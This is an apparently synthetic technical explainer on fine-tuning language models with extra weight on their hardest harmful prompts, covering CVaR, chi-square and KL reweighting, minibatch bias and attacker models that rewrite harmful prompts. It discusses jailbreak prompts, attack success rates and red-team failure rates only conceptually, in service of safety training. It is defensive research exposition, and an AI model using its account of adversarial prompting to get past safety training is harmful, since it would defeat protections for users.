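# Distributionally robust and hard-example-weighted fine-tuning of language models on harmful prompts

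## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on its hardest prompts?

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to respond safely to harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and is usually part of instruction tuning, in which the model learns to follow requests. Developers fine-tune the model on a collection of prompts and must decide how much weight to give each one. The simplest option is to weight all prompts equally. Another is to give extra weight to the prompts that the current model handles worst, which developers find by searching an existing collection or by training a second model to write them. Both methods can be described mathematically as distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes a model's loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of its average loss.

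### How safety fine-tuning works

Most safety fine-tuning begins with supervised examples, each pairing a prompt with a target response. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the target, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The target is usually a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful answer for a harmless one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In the training mix behind *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety data, harmful prompts supplied 4.2% of the training signal and culturally localized harmful prompts another 1.8%. Interest in hard prompts starts with the few percent of prompts that still get unsafe responses after such training.

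Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a judge (a model or classifier that rates responses or prompts) scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used both stages for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model was given the safety policy and wrote target responses, and a judge discarded the unsafe ones. In the reinforcement stage, the reward for each response was its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a response with a safety score of 0 received no reward, however helpful it was.

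### The per-prompt loss and its labels

The per-prompt loss measures how badly the model responds to one prompt. In supervised training, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target response. In reinforcement learning, it can be one minus the average reward over several sampled responses. A third version is the fraction of sampled responses that a judge marks as harmful. This fraction estimates the probability that a response to the prompt is marked harmful, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt's elicitation probability and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls query risk.

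These measures can rank prompts differently. If a model refuses a request in words quite unlike the target refusal, its cross-entropy on that prompt is high but its harmful fraction is zero. "Hardest" is therefore ambiguous unless the loss is specified.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the harmful fraction directly. They sampled 64 responses from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts, meaning prompts written or altered to get past a model's safety training, and labeled each response by a vote of three classifiers. The model never responded harmfully to 2,607 of the prompts and always did to 5. Of the remaining 2,388, 741 drew a harmful response less than 5% of the time, and only 115 did so at least 80% of the time. The losses are heavily skewed, since most prompts are easy and few are hard.

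Every such number depends on two judgements. One is whether the prompt is harmful, which determines the target, and the other is whether the response is acceptable, which determines the score. Human annotators made these decisions for some of the standard collections. BeaverTails, which *Every Sample Counts* (2026) used for its safety experiments, holds 330,000 human-annotated pairs of prompts and responses in 14 safety categories. But with 64 responses per prompt, an automated judge has to score the responses, and it makes mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared an automated judge with a human reader on 200 responses. The two agreed on 80%, and the human rejected about one in five of the failures that the judge had flagged. Some prompts will therefore have a high measured loss because the judge wrongly flagged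 acceptable responses.

The usual summary of these scores is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. If the loss is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and the tester samples one response per prompt, this rate is the average loss over the adversarial prompts. The rate depends on how many responses the tester generates for each prompt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one answer per question from greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% drew at least one.

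### What an average leaves out

A prompt distribution describes how likely each prompt is to appear in training or in use. Developers choose the training distribution and users determine the distribution in use, so the two seldom match. Test results also depend on the prompt distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often rare and severe behaviour occurs and found that the estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions.

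Average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM), takes the training distribution as given and minimizes the mean of the per-prompt losses. In practice, developers still weight the data by deciding how many harmless prompts to mix in. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), for instance, adds the loss on harmful prompts to the loss on harmless ones, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. However, all harmful prompts have the same weight as one another.

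A model's mean loss doesn't show whether its failures are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose we average over 10,000 prompts, with a loss of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. A model that always fails on 100 of the prompts and never on the rest has a mean loss of 0.01. So does a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. But a user who finds one of the first model's 100 bad prompts can get a harmful response whenever they want.

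Broadwater and Broadwater observed something close to this in a real model. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through Gemma 3n E4B, a small model from Google. With five responses per prompt, 0.63% of responses were unsafe, and 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, the unsafe rate was the same, but 290 prompts did. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average unsafe rate accurately, but that rate was almost no help in estimating how many prompts could fail.

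Averages also affect what training corrects. Under cross-entropy, even a prompt the model handles well has a small loss. Suppose 9,900 easy prompts have a loss of 0.05 each and 100 hard ones have a loss of 3 each. The easy prompts then contribute 495 to the total and the hard ones 300. Halving the loss on the easy prompts lowers the total by about 248, more than four-fifths of the reduction from eliminating the hard prompts' loss entirely. The objective favours halving the easy prompts' loss if that is easier, although doing so changes almost nothing about safety.

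Ordinary training also corrects rare mistakes slowly. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) trained an image classifier to detect faces. Once its error had fallen to 0.13%, only one example in 769 was still informative, so a typical batch of 64 contained none. Ordinary training had not removed the last training errors after 14,000 passes over the data. A method that drew half its examples according to their past losses removed them in about 30 passes, and its error on new images was 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for ordinary training. The comparison favoured the second method because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first discarded every image that a trained network could not label correctly, whereas safety data may still contain such examples.

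### High loss and high harm

The hardest prompts for a model are those with the highest loss, which depends on both the prompt and the model. They can differ from the most dangerous prompts, because how bad the consequences could be depends on the topic. For example, an instruction-tuned model will normally refuse a blunt request for instructions to make a nerve agent, so the loss is near zero even though the potential harm is grave. A long role-play prompt that gets the same model to write a mild insult may have a loss close to 1, though the harm is slight.

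Failure rates by topic support this. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% and 1.17% against two Fable models from the same company. The topic was equally dangerous in all three cases, but the loss was about 8 to 33 times as high for Opus 4.8. Loss also changes as the model learns, so a developer who weights prompts by loss has to keep measuring it, whereas weights based on harm can be fixed in advance because the harm of a topic stays the same.

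Weighting by loss amounts to weighting by harm under two conditions. The loss must include severity, for example by multiplying the probability of a harmful response by its severity, and the model must fail about equally often on every topic. The first condition depends on how the loss is designed. The safety score that Yuan and colleagues used is lowest for severe or definite violations and intermediate for borderline ones, so among equally helpful unsafe responses, the worst produce the greatest loss. The second condition seldom holds, as the cybersecurity figures show. When it fails, a dangerous topic that the model already handles well gets little weight, which is sensible if the aim is to correct failures but worrying if the aim is to keep a margin of safety.

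Many losses meet neither condition. Gupta and colleagues count harmful responses without regard to severity and list this as something future work should change. Ignoring severity can also matter for testing. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the severity of what tool-using AI agents did under attack. A filter on the available tools brought one model's attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached the fourth level of the paper's severity scale through another channel.

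### Reweighting old prompts and generating new ones

Developers can emphasize hard prompts by selecting them from a collection they already have. Gupta and colleagues sorted their prompts by the fraction of the model's responses that were harmful, discarded those on which the model always or never failed, and fine-tuned on the hardest half of the rest. They used one of the model's own safe responses to each prompt as the training target. Selecting a subset is a crude form of reweighting that gives every chosen prompt equal weight and every other prompt zero weight. Smoother schemes raise a prompt's weight gradually with its loss, but neither approach can emphasize prompts that are missing from the collection.

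Some methods address that limit by using a second model to write new prompts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that training on a fixed dataset leaves a model vulnerable to attacks absent from the data, so it trains an attacker jointly with the defender, the model that has to respond safely. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker rewrites a harmful seed prompt and the defender responds to the rewritten version. Training updates the defender to respond more safely and the attacker to write prompts that defeat it, so the supply of hard prompts changes as the defender improves.

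Both methods pursue one objective. Choose the model's parameters so that the expected loss is as small as possible under whichever prompt distribution, out of a chosen set, makes it largest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ell(\theta; x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a prompt, ℓ(θ; x) for the loss on that prompt, and q for a distribution over prompts. The ambiguity set 𝒬 contains the distributions from which DRO takes the worst one. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) treats the formula as a game in which one player sets the parameters and an adversary sets the distribution.

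The worst-case loss depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. If it contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to average-loss training. If it contains every possible weighting of the training prompts, the adversary puts all the weight on the single worst prompt. For the model that always fails on 100 prompts out of 10,000, the loss is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Useful sets lie between these extremes. Michel and colleagues point out that if 𝒬 includes the distribution the model will meet in use, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss there, but that too large a set may include distributions on which no model can do well. They also caution that when both players are neural networks trained by gradient steps, no general theorem guarantees that training converges.

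### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers had been weighting hard examples for about two decades before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1995, trains a sequence of simple classifiers and reweights the examples between rounds. In the form that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give, if a classifier has a weighted error of 10%, the algorithm triples the weight of each misclassified example and divides the weight of each correct one by three. The misclassified examples, which had a tenth of the total weight, then have half of it in the next round. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler count AdaBoost among the methods that aim to minimize the maximal loss instead of the average.

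Computer vision researchers came to the same idea while training object detectors. A detector examines from about 70 up to 100,000 background regions for every object, and most of the background is easy to classify. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained face detectors by repeatedly adding the detector's own false alarms to the training set. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) moved the selection inside each training step. Its detector computed the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, removed near-duplicates, and learned from the 128 with the highest loss.

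Focal loss replaced this sharp cut with a smooth one. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) multiplied each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is a setting that worked best at 2. With that setting, an example at p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while a misclassified example keeps at least a quarter. Lin and colleagues noted that this is the opposite of a robust loss in statistics, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors because they may be outliers. The "robust" in DRO refers to changes in the distribution and does not imply protection against bad data.

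The attacker models grew out of adversarial training, which altered the examples themselves. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats the work of Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) and Madry and colleagues (2017) as the traditional form, in which an adversary may change each input by a bounded amount and training minimizes the worst resulting loss. Text has no equally natural bound, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Michel and colleagues used a language model as the adversary in text classification, including the detection of toxic comments, and kept it close to the training data using KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. By November 2025, the International AI Safety Report (2025) listed new approaches to adversarial training among recent advances in making general-purpose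 AI more resistant to misuse.

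## How does the choice of ambiguity set determine the weight on each prompt?

For a fixed collection of N prompts, the adversary chooses a distribution by giving each prompt a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Prompt i starts with weight pᵢ, usually 1/N, and the adversary changes this to qᵢ, moving weight toward prompts with high losses as far as the ambiguity set allows. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient of the worst-case loss, which training uses to update the parameters, as the sum of the per-prompt gradients, each multiplied by its qᵢ. A developer can instead draw prompts with probabilities qᵢ and leave their gradients unweighted. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) shows that this produces the same step on average.

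For example, a dataset might contain ten equally likely prompts, six with a loss of 0.1 and four with losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The mean loss is then 0.81. If the losses are cross-entropies, the model gives the target response a probability of about 90% on each of the six easy prompts and under 2% on the hardest one.

### CVaR: a cap on each weight

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of prompts. In its ambiguity set, no prompt's weight may exceed 1/α times its original weight:

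$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{CVaR}}=\Big\{q:\ 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \ \sum_i q_i=1\Big\}$$

The adversary maximizes the loss by raising the weight on the hardest prompt to the cap, then the next hardest, until the weights add up to 1. With α = 0.2, each of the ten prompts can rise from a weight of 0.1 to at most 0.5. The two hardest get 0.5 each, the other eight get nothing, and the worst-case loss, or CVaR, is (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0. If αN isn't a whole number, one prompt gets the remaining weight. With α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, so the three hardest prompts get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the CVaR is 2.6. The CVaR equals the mean loss when α = 1 and the largest single loss when α is 1/N or less.

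The same quantity has a dual form, which replaces the maximization over N weights with a minimization over one number η:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on prompt i, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is a threshold separating the prompts that get weight from those that don't. In the example, any η from 1 to 2 gives 3.0. At η = 2, only the hardest prompt has a loss above η, and the formula gives 2 + 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 3.

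CVaR also limits the loss on groups of prompts that nobody has labeled. Suppose some kind of prompt makes up at least a fraction α of the data. A distribution containing only those prompts multiplies their weights by at most 1/α, so it belongs to the ambiguity set, and the model's mean loss on them can't exceed the CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this bound in *DORO*. To use it, a developer needs to know only the size of the smallest group that matters. Group DRO, in which the adversary chooses weights on predefined groups, also needs the group labels.

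Some papers define the CVaR level as 1 − α. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026), CVaR at level 0.95 averages over the worst 5% of outcomes, which is α = 0.05 here.

### Chi-square balls: a budget for squared changes

The chi-square divergence charges the adversary for the square of each relative change in weight:

$$D_{\chi^2}(q,p)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\Big)^2$$

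The ambiguity set is a ball, meaning every distribution whose divergence from p is at most a radius ρ. Tripling a prompt's weight uses four times as much of this budget as doubling it, so the adversary spreads its changes over many prompts. Levy and colleagues give the dual form and the resulting weights:

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\},\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i\,(\ell_i-\eta)_+}{\sum_j p_j\,(\ell_j-\eta)_+}$$

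There is again a threshold η, but above it the weight rises in a straight line with the loss. If the ball is small enough that every prompt keeps some weight, a simpler formula from Gotoh and colleagues applies:

$$q_i=p_i\Big(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\Big)$$

The worst-case loss is then the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The ten losses have a standard deviation of about 1.21. At ρ = 0.5, √(2ρ) equals 1, so the worst-case loss is 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02. The hardest prompt gets 36% of the weight, and each easy prompt gets 4%.

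When the radius ρ is above about 1.46, the simple formula would give the six easy prompts negative weights, so the adversary sets those weights to zero and recalculates the threshold. At ρ = 2, the three hardest prompts get 65%, 27% and 8% of the weight, the other seven get none, and the worst-case loss is 3.22.

The radius of a given ball depends on how a paper defines the divergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half, so the ball of radius 0.5 above has radius 1 in that convention. A developer who copied 0.5 without converting it would get a worst-case loss of 1.67.

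Zhai and colleagues relate this ball to CVaR through the Cressie-Read family of sets, which includes both. The worst-case loss over a chi-square ball of radius ½(1/α − 1)² is at least the CVaR at α, so minimizing this loss also controls the CVaR, and therefore the loss on any group of size α. But the bound can be very loose. For α = 0.2 the radius is 8, and a radius of 4.5 already lets the adversary put all the weight on one of the ten prompts, so the bound is the largest loss, 4. A radius of ½(1/α − 1), which is 2 here, would have been enough, because no weights that obey the CVaR cap have a larger divergence.

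### KL balls: exponential weights

The third set uses the KL divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). The weights are easiest to derive if the adversary first pays a price for divergence instead of facing a hard limit. Let that price be τ, the temperature. The adversary then solves

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\ \sum_i q_i=1$$

To handle the constraint, subtract μ(Σ qᵢ − 1), where μ is a number to be determined, and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

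$$\ell_i-\tau\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\Big)-\mu=0$$

Solving for qᵢ gives pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) times a factor that is the same for every prompt. The weights must add up to 1, which fixes that factor:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\tau}$$

The objective is concave in q, so this is the maximum. To find its value, note that log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = ℓᵢ/τ − log Z. The penalty is therefore Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ log Z. Subtracting it from the expected loss cancels the first term and leaves

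$$\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

This is the log-sum-exp loss. The identity behind it is due to Donsker and Varadhan, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves it in a more general form. For a ball of radius ρ instead of a price, the dual form adds τρ and minimizes over the temperature:

$$\max_{\text{KL}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i=\min_{\tau\ge 0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big\}$$

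At temperature 1, the ten values of exp(ℓᵢ) add up to about 73.0. The hardest prompt contributes e⁴ ≈ 54.6 of that, so its weight is 75%. The expected loss under these weights is 3.25. The log-sum-exp loss is lower, at 1.99, because it subtracts the weights' KL divergence, which is 1.26. Temperature 1 is therefore optimal for a ball of radius 1.26, and with that radius the dual form also gives 1.26 + 1.99 = 3.25.

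With KL weights, the ratio of two prompts' weights at a given temperature depends only on the difference between their losses. At temperature 1, a difference of 2 gives the harder prompt e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. The temperature must therefore suit the scale of the loss. If the loss is the fraction of responses marked harmful, then at temperature 1 a prompt whose responses are all marked harmful gets only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a prompt with none marked harmful. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the same temperature can put nearly all the weight on one prompt.

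A fixed temperature and a fixed radius also affect the weights differently as training proceeds. Suppose training divides all ten losses by four. At a fixed temperature of 1, the hardest prompt's weight falls from 75% to 21%, so the emphasis fades as the model improves. With a fixed radius, the optimal temperature falls to 0.25 and the weights don't change.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL ball in safety training and compares three ways to set the temperature variable. It can be learned along with the model, solved for again at every step, or fixed, which performed substantially worse in the paper's experiments. The objective combines the ball with a small fixed penalty coefficient κ, and the effective temperature is the sum of κ and the temperature variable. κ therefore sets a floor on the effective temperature,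 which stops the weights from collapsing onto one example.

### The weights side by side

| Loss on the prompt | Plain average | Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | KL, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (each of six) | 10% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.4% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 11.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 19.8% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 36.3% | 50% | 74.8% |
| Weighted loss | 0.81 | 2.02 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
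| Effective number of prompts | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |

The last row is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of how many examples a weighted average effectively uses. It shows that the columns' sets differ in size as well as shape. At temperature 2, the KL weights put 38% on the hardest prompt and give a weighted loss of 1.96, close to the chi-square column. Sets with equal radii can also differ in size: a KL ball of radius 0.5 puts 47% on the hardest prompt and gives a weighted loss of 2.28.

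For very small balls, the difference in shape nearly disappears. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for every smooth divergence of this type, the worst-case loss is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is √(2ρ) for both KL and chi-square with the factor of one half. A developer who wants only a slight tilt toward hard prompts can therefore choose either.

With larger sets, the choice matters most for extreme losses. Suppose the hardest prompt's loss rises from 4 to 8 while the other nine losses stay the same. Its CVaR weight stays at 50%, because CVaR weights depend only on how the losses rank. Its chi-square weight rises from 36% to 39%. Its KL weight at temperature 1 rises from 75% to more than 99%, so training depends almost entirely on that one prompt. This may be welcome if the prompt is a dangerous jailbreak (a prompt that gets past safety training),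 but the prompt could also be mislabelled.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, study risk measures such as CVaR in training on human preferences, and they allow the risk measure to act on several sources of variation, including the prompts. In their analysis, applying it to the prompts changes the course of training but not the optimal behaviour on each prompt. This is because a model that could minimize its loss on every prompt separately would reach the same optimum under any set of positive weights. Weights matter when prompts compete, because they share parameters or because training stops early. Both are normal in fine-tuning, but a model with enough capacity and training steps may end up much the same under average-loss training as under DRO.

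### Which sets do common training rules use?

Training on the k largest of N losses minimizes CVaR at α = k/N. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, proposed the average of the k largest losses as a compromise between the mean and the maximum, and *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021) explains the link to CVaR. Shrivastava and colleagues trained their object detector on 128 of about 4,000 regions in each batch, so α was roughly 0.03 within the batch.

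Gupta and colleagues' choice of the hardest half of their filtered prompts resembles CVaR at α = 0.5 but differs in two ways. They ranked the prompts before fine-tuning, so the selection didn't change as the losses did. They also ranked by one loss, the harmful fraction, and trained on another, the cross-entropy. A DRO adversary would reselect prompts throughout training, using the loss that training minimizes. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), which combines reweighting with small changes to the examples, points out that the threshold below which examples get zero weight moves during training. An example with zero weight regains weight if its loss rises above that threshold.

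Exponential tilting is the KL case. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define the t-tilted loss as

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\Big)$$

With t = 1/τ, the tilted loss is the log-sum-exp loss for equally likely prompts, and *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) also describes it as a worst-case reweighting with a KL penalty. It approaches the mean loss as t approaches 0 and the largest loss as t grows. Li and colleagues also allow negative t, which protects against outliers by reducing the influence of high losses. The weights then favour prompts on which the model already does well, the opposite of the adversary's aim, so no single value of t can both emphasize hard prompts and suppress outliers.

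Focal loss is only loosely related to weighting by an ambiguity set. Its multiplier, (1 − p)^γ, depends only on the probability p of that example's own target. The multipliers don't add up to 1, and an example's weight doesn't fall when another example becomes harder. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) groups focal loss with CVaR as a method that concentrates on the hardest examples at each step.

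Focal loss can also give the hardest prompt slightly less weight than the second hardest, which can't happen under CVaR, chi-square or KL when all prompts start with equal weight. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.75 for the second-hardest prompt, whose cross-entropy is 2, and 0.96 for the hardest, whose cross-entropy is 4, so it hardly distinguishes them. But the multiplier also changes with p, which adds a term to the gradient. With that term included, focal loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1.22 for the second-hardest prompt and by 1.11 for the hardest.

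### Why these sets can only reweight existing prompts

In all three sets, a prompt with original probability zero keeps weight zero. CVaR caps each weight at 1/α times the original weight, so the cap for such a prompt is zero. The chi-square and KL divergences are infinite if q puts any weight where p has none, so no ball of finite radius contains such a q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that when p is the training collection, the adversary can choose only among distributions on the observed examples.

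A low worst-case loss therefore covers only the prompts in the collection. In the example, the worst-case loss can't exceed 4, the largest loss among the ten prompts, however large the ambiguity set is. If a user writes an eleventh prompt in a style that the collection lacks, and the model's loss on it is 6, no choice of α, ρ or τ would have given that prompt weight or included it in the bound. A larger radius only lets training shift more weight to the highest-loss prompts among the same ten.

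Sets based on distance between examples can give weight to prompts outside the collection. A Wasserstein ball limits the total distance over which the adversary moves probability, so the adversary may move a little probability from an observed example to a new one. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that, if all distances are finite, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any outcome. Gotoh and colleagues find that the effect of a small Wasserstein ball depends on the steepest increase in loss available by moving away from an observed point, whereas the effect of the divergence sets depends on the spread of the observed losses. To use a Wasserstein ball for prompts, a developer would have to define a distance between requests that tracks their meaning. A developer can also go beyond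 the collection by using prompts written by an attacker model.

### What small batches miss

The exact weights depend on the current loss on every prompt in the collection, which is too slow to compute at every step. Training therefore normally applies the CVaR, chi-square or KL rule within a minibatch, a small random sample of prompts. The resulting estimate of the worst-case loss is too low on average, whereas the ordinary mean loss, averaged over many batches, equals the mean of the whole collection.

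The dual form shows why. The worst-case loss of the full collection is a minimum over a single threshold η shared by all the data. Each batch instead gets its own η, chosen to minimize that batch's value. The average of these separate minima is no higher than the minimum with one shared threshold.

The effect is large in the example, where the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3.0. If each batch contains two prompts drawn at random with replacement, the CVaR of a batch is its larger loss, which averages 1.35. The average batch CVaR rises to 2.38 for batches of 5, 2.62 for batches of 10 and 2.88 for batches of 50.

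The weights change too. A third of the batches of 5 contain neither of the two hardest prompts, and in those batches an easier prompt gets all the weight. Over many batches, the prompts with losses 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 get 41%, 26%, 16% and 9% of the weight, and each easy prompt gets about 1%. The exact CVaR weights are 50% on each of the two hardest prompts and zero elsewhere, so batching makes the weights fall off gradually, similar to those in the chi-square column. *Ordered SGD* (2019) trained on the largest losses in each minibatch and noted that this objective differs from the average top-k loss. Levy and colleagues call its method essentially identical to their minibatch estimator for CVaR.

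They also prove how quickly the error shrinks. If losses lie between 0 and B and each batch contains n prompts, the shortfall for CVaR is at most of order

$$B\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\Big\}$$

The shortfall depends on αn, the average number of prompts in a batch that come from the worst fraction α. To hold the shortfall to about 0.05 when losses lie between 0 and 1, a batch would need around 4,000 prompts at α = 0.1 and 40,000 at α = 0.01, leaving out constant factors. This rate can't be improved in general, because losses that take only two values attain it. A judge that marks each response harmful or safe produces such losses. If the losses vary smoothly around the threshold, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

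When a batch holds fewer than 1/α prompts, the rule uses only the hardest prompt in it. At α = 0.01, for example, a batch of 64 is too small to average over a tail, so lowering α further has no effect. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) used this fallback in its comparison method, with batches of 512. Its own algorithm, designed to minimize CVaR across batches, reached slightly lower CVaRs than the per-batch rule and much lower CVaRs than ordinary training.

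Training also takes more computation when α is small. To get within ε of the lowest possible CVaR, Levy and colleagues' best method needs on the order of 1/(αε²) per-example gradients, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for the ordinary mean. They also prove that no method that learns by sampling examples can do substantially better in the worst case. Going from the worst 10% of prompts to the worst 1% therefore takes about ten times as much computation for the same accuracy. For an older approach, which takes gradient steps on the dual form, the guaranteed number of gradients grows with 1/α², so the same change would multiply it by a hundred. These results assume convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and language models don't satisfy that assumption. The analysis of the minibatch shortfall doesn't depend on it.

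The experiments in the same paper gave better results than its worst-case theory suggests. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using a mix of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones for one task and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for the other. With nearly every batch size above 10, the final worst-case loss was close to the best achievable, except with the chi-square ball on the digits. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the optimum with 9 to 36 times less work than using all the data at every step. The batch estimates of the worst-case loss were still too low, as the theory predicts, but the parameters that minimized them were also nearly optimal for the true objective. An alternative estimator that removes almost all the bias was so noisy that it did worse in practice.

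On the digits, DRO cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with average-loss training, while barely increasing the average loss. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points while average accuracy fell by about 1.

This may not carry over to safety fine-tuning, where the tail is often much smaller and the data scarcer. Horwitz and colleagues consider the bias especially damaging when fine-tuning language models on few samples, because smaller training steps don't remove it. They add a second, faster process that tracks and corrects the bias, leaving only the random error that any sampling-based method has.

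The collected prompts are only a sample of those that users might send, and no correction during training can make up for a small sample. Only 50 of the 5,000 adversarial prompts that Gupta and colleagues started from are in the worst 1%. Errors in the losses of tail prompts also change the CVaR more than the mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in the estimated distribution can change the CVaR by up to 1/α times the size of the error. In the ten-prompt example, overestimating the hardest prompt's loss by 1 raises the mean by 0.1 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 by 0.5.

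## Which ambiguity set do an attacker's prompts define?

If an attacker model is trained with a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, its ideal prompts are again the worst case in a KL ball. But this ball is centred on the reference model's output instead of a list of collected prompts, so it can include prompts missing from that list. Real attackers depart from this ideal because of their judges, rewards and training limits.

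### A language model as the adversary

In the method that Michel and colleagues call parametric DRO, a text classifier trains against a language model:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\psi:\ \text{KL}(q_\psi,\,p)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here x is a text, y is its label, p is the data distribution, and ψ denotes the parameters of the language model that serves as the adversary. The ambiguity set is smaller than the full KL ball because it contains only the distributions that this model can represent. An exact KL adversary can weight each example separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every text, so making one text more likely tends to make similar texts more likely too.

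Michel and colleagues trained the classifier on real examples and multiplied each loss by q_ψ(x, y)/q_ψ₀(x, y), where ψ₀ is the adversary's parameters after they had fitted it to the training data. This ratio estimates how much more likely the adversary has made the example. It starts at 1 for every example, so the first step is the same as in average-loss training. They decided against training on texts that the adversary generates because the adversary would then be the classifier's only source of examples. If it started badly, or began to produce unrealistic texts or wrong labels, the classifier would learn from those bad examples.

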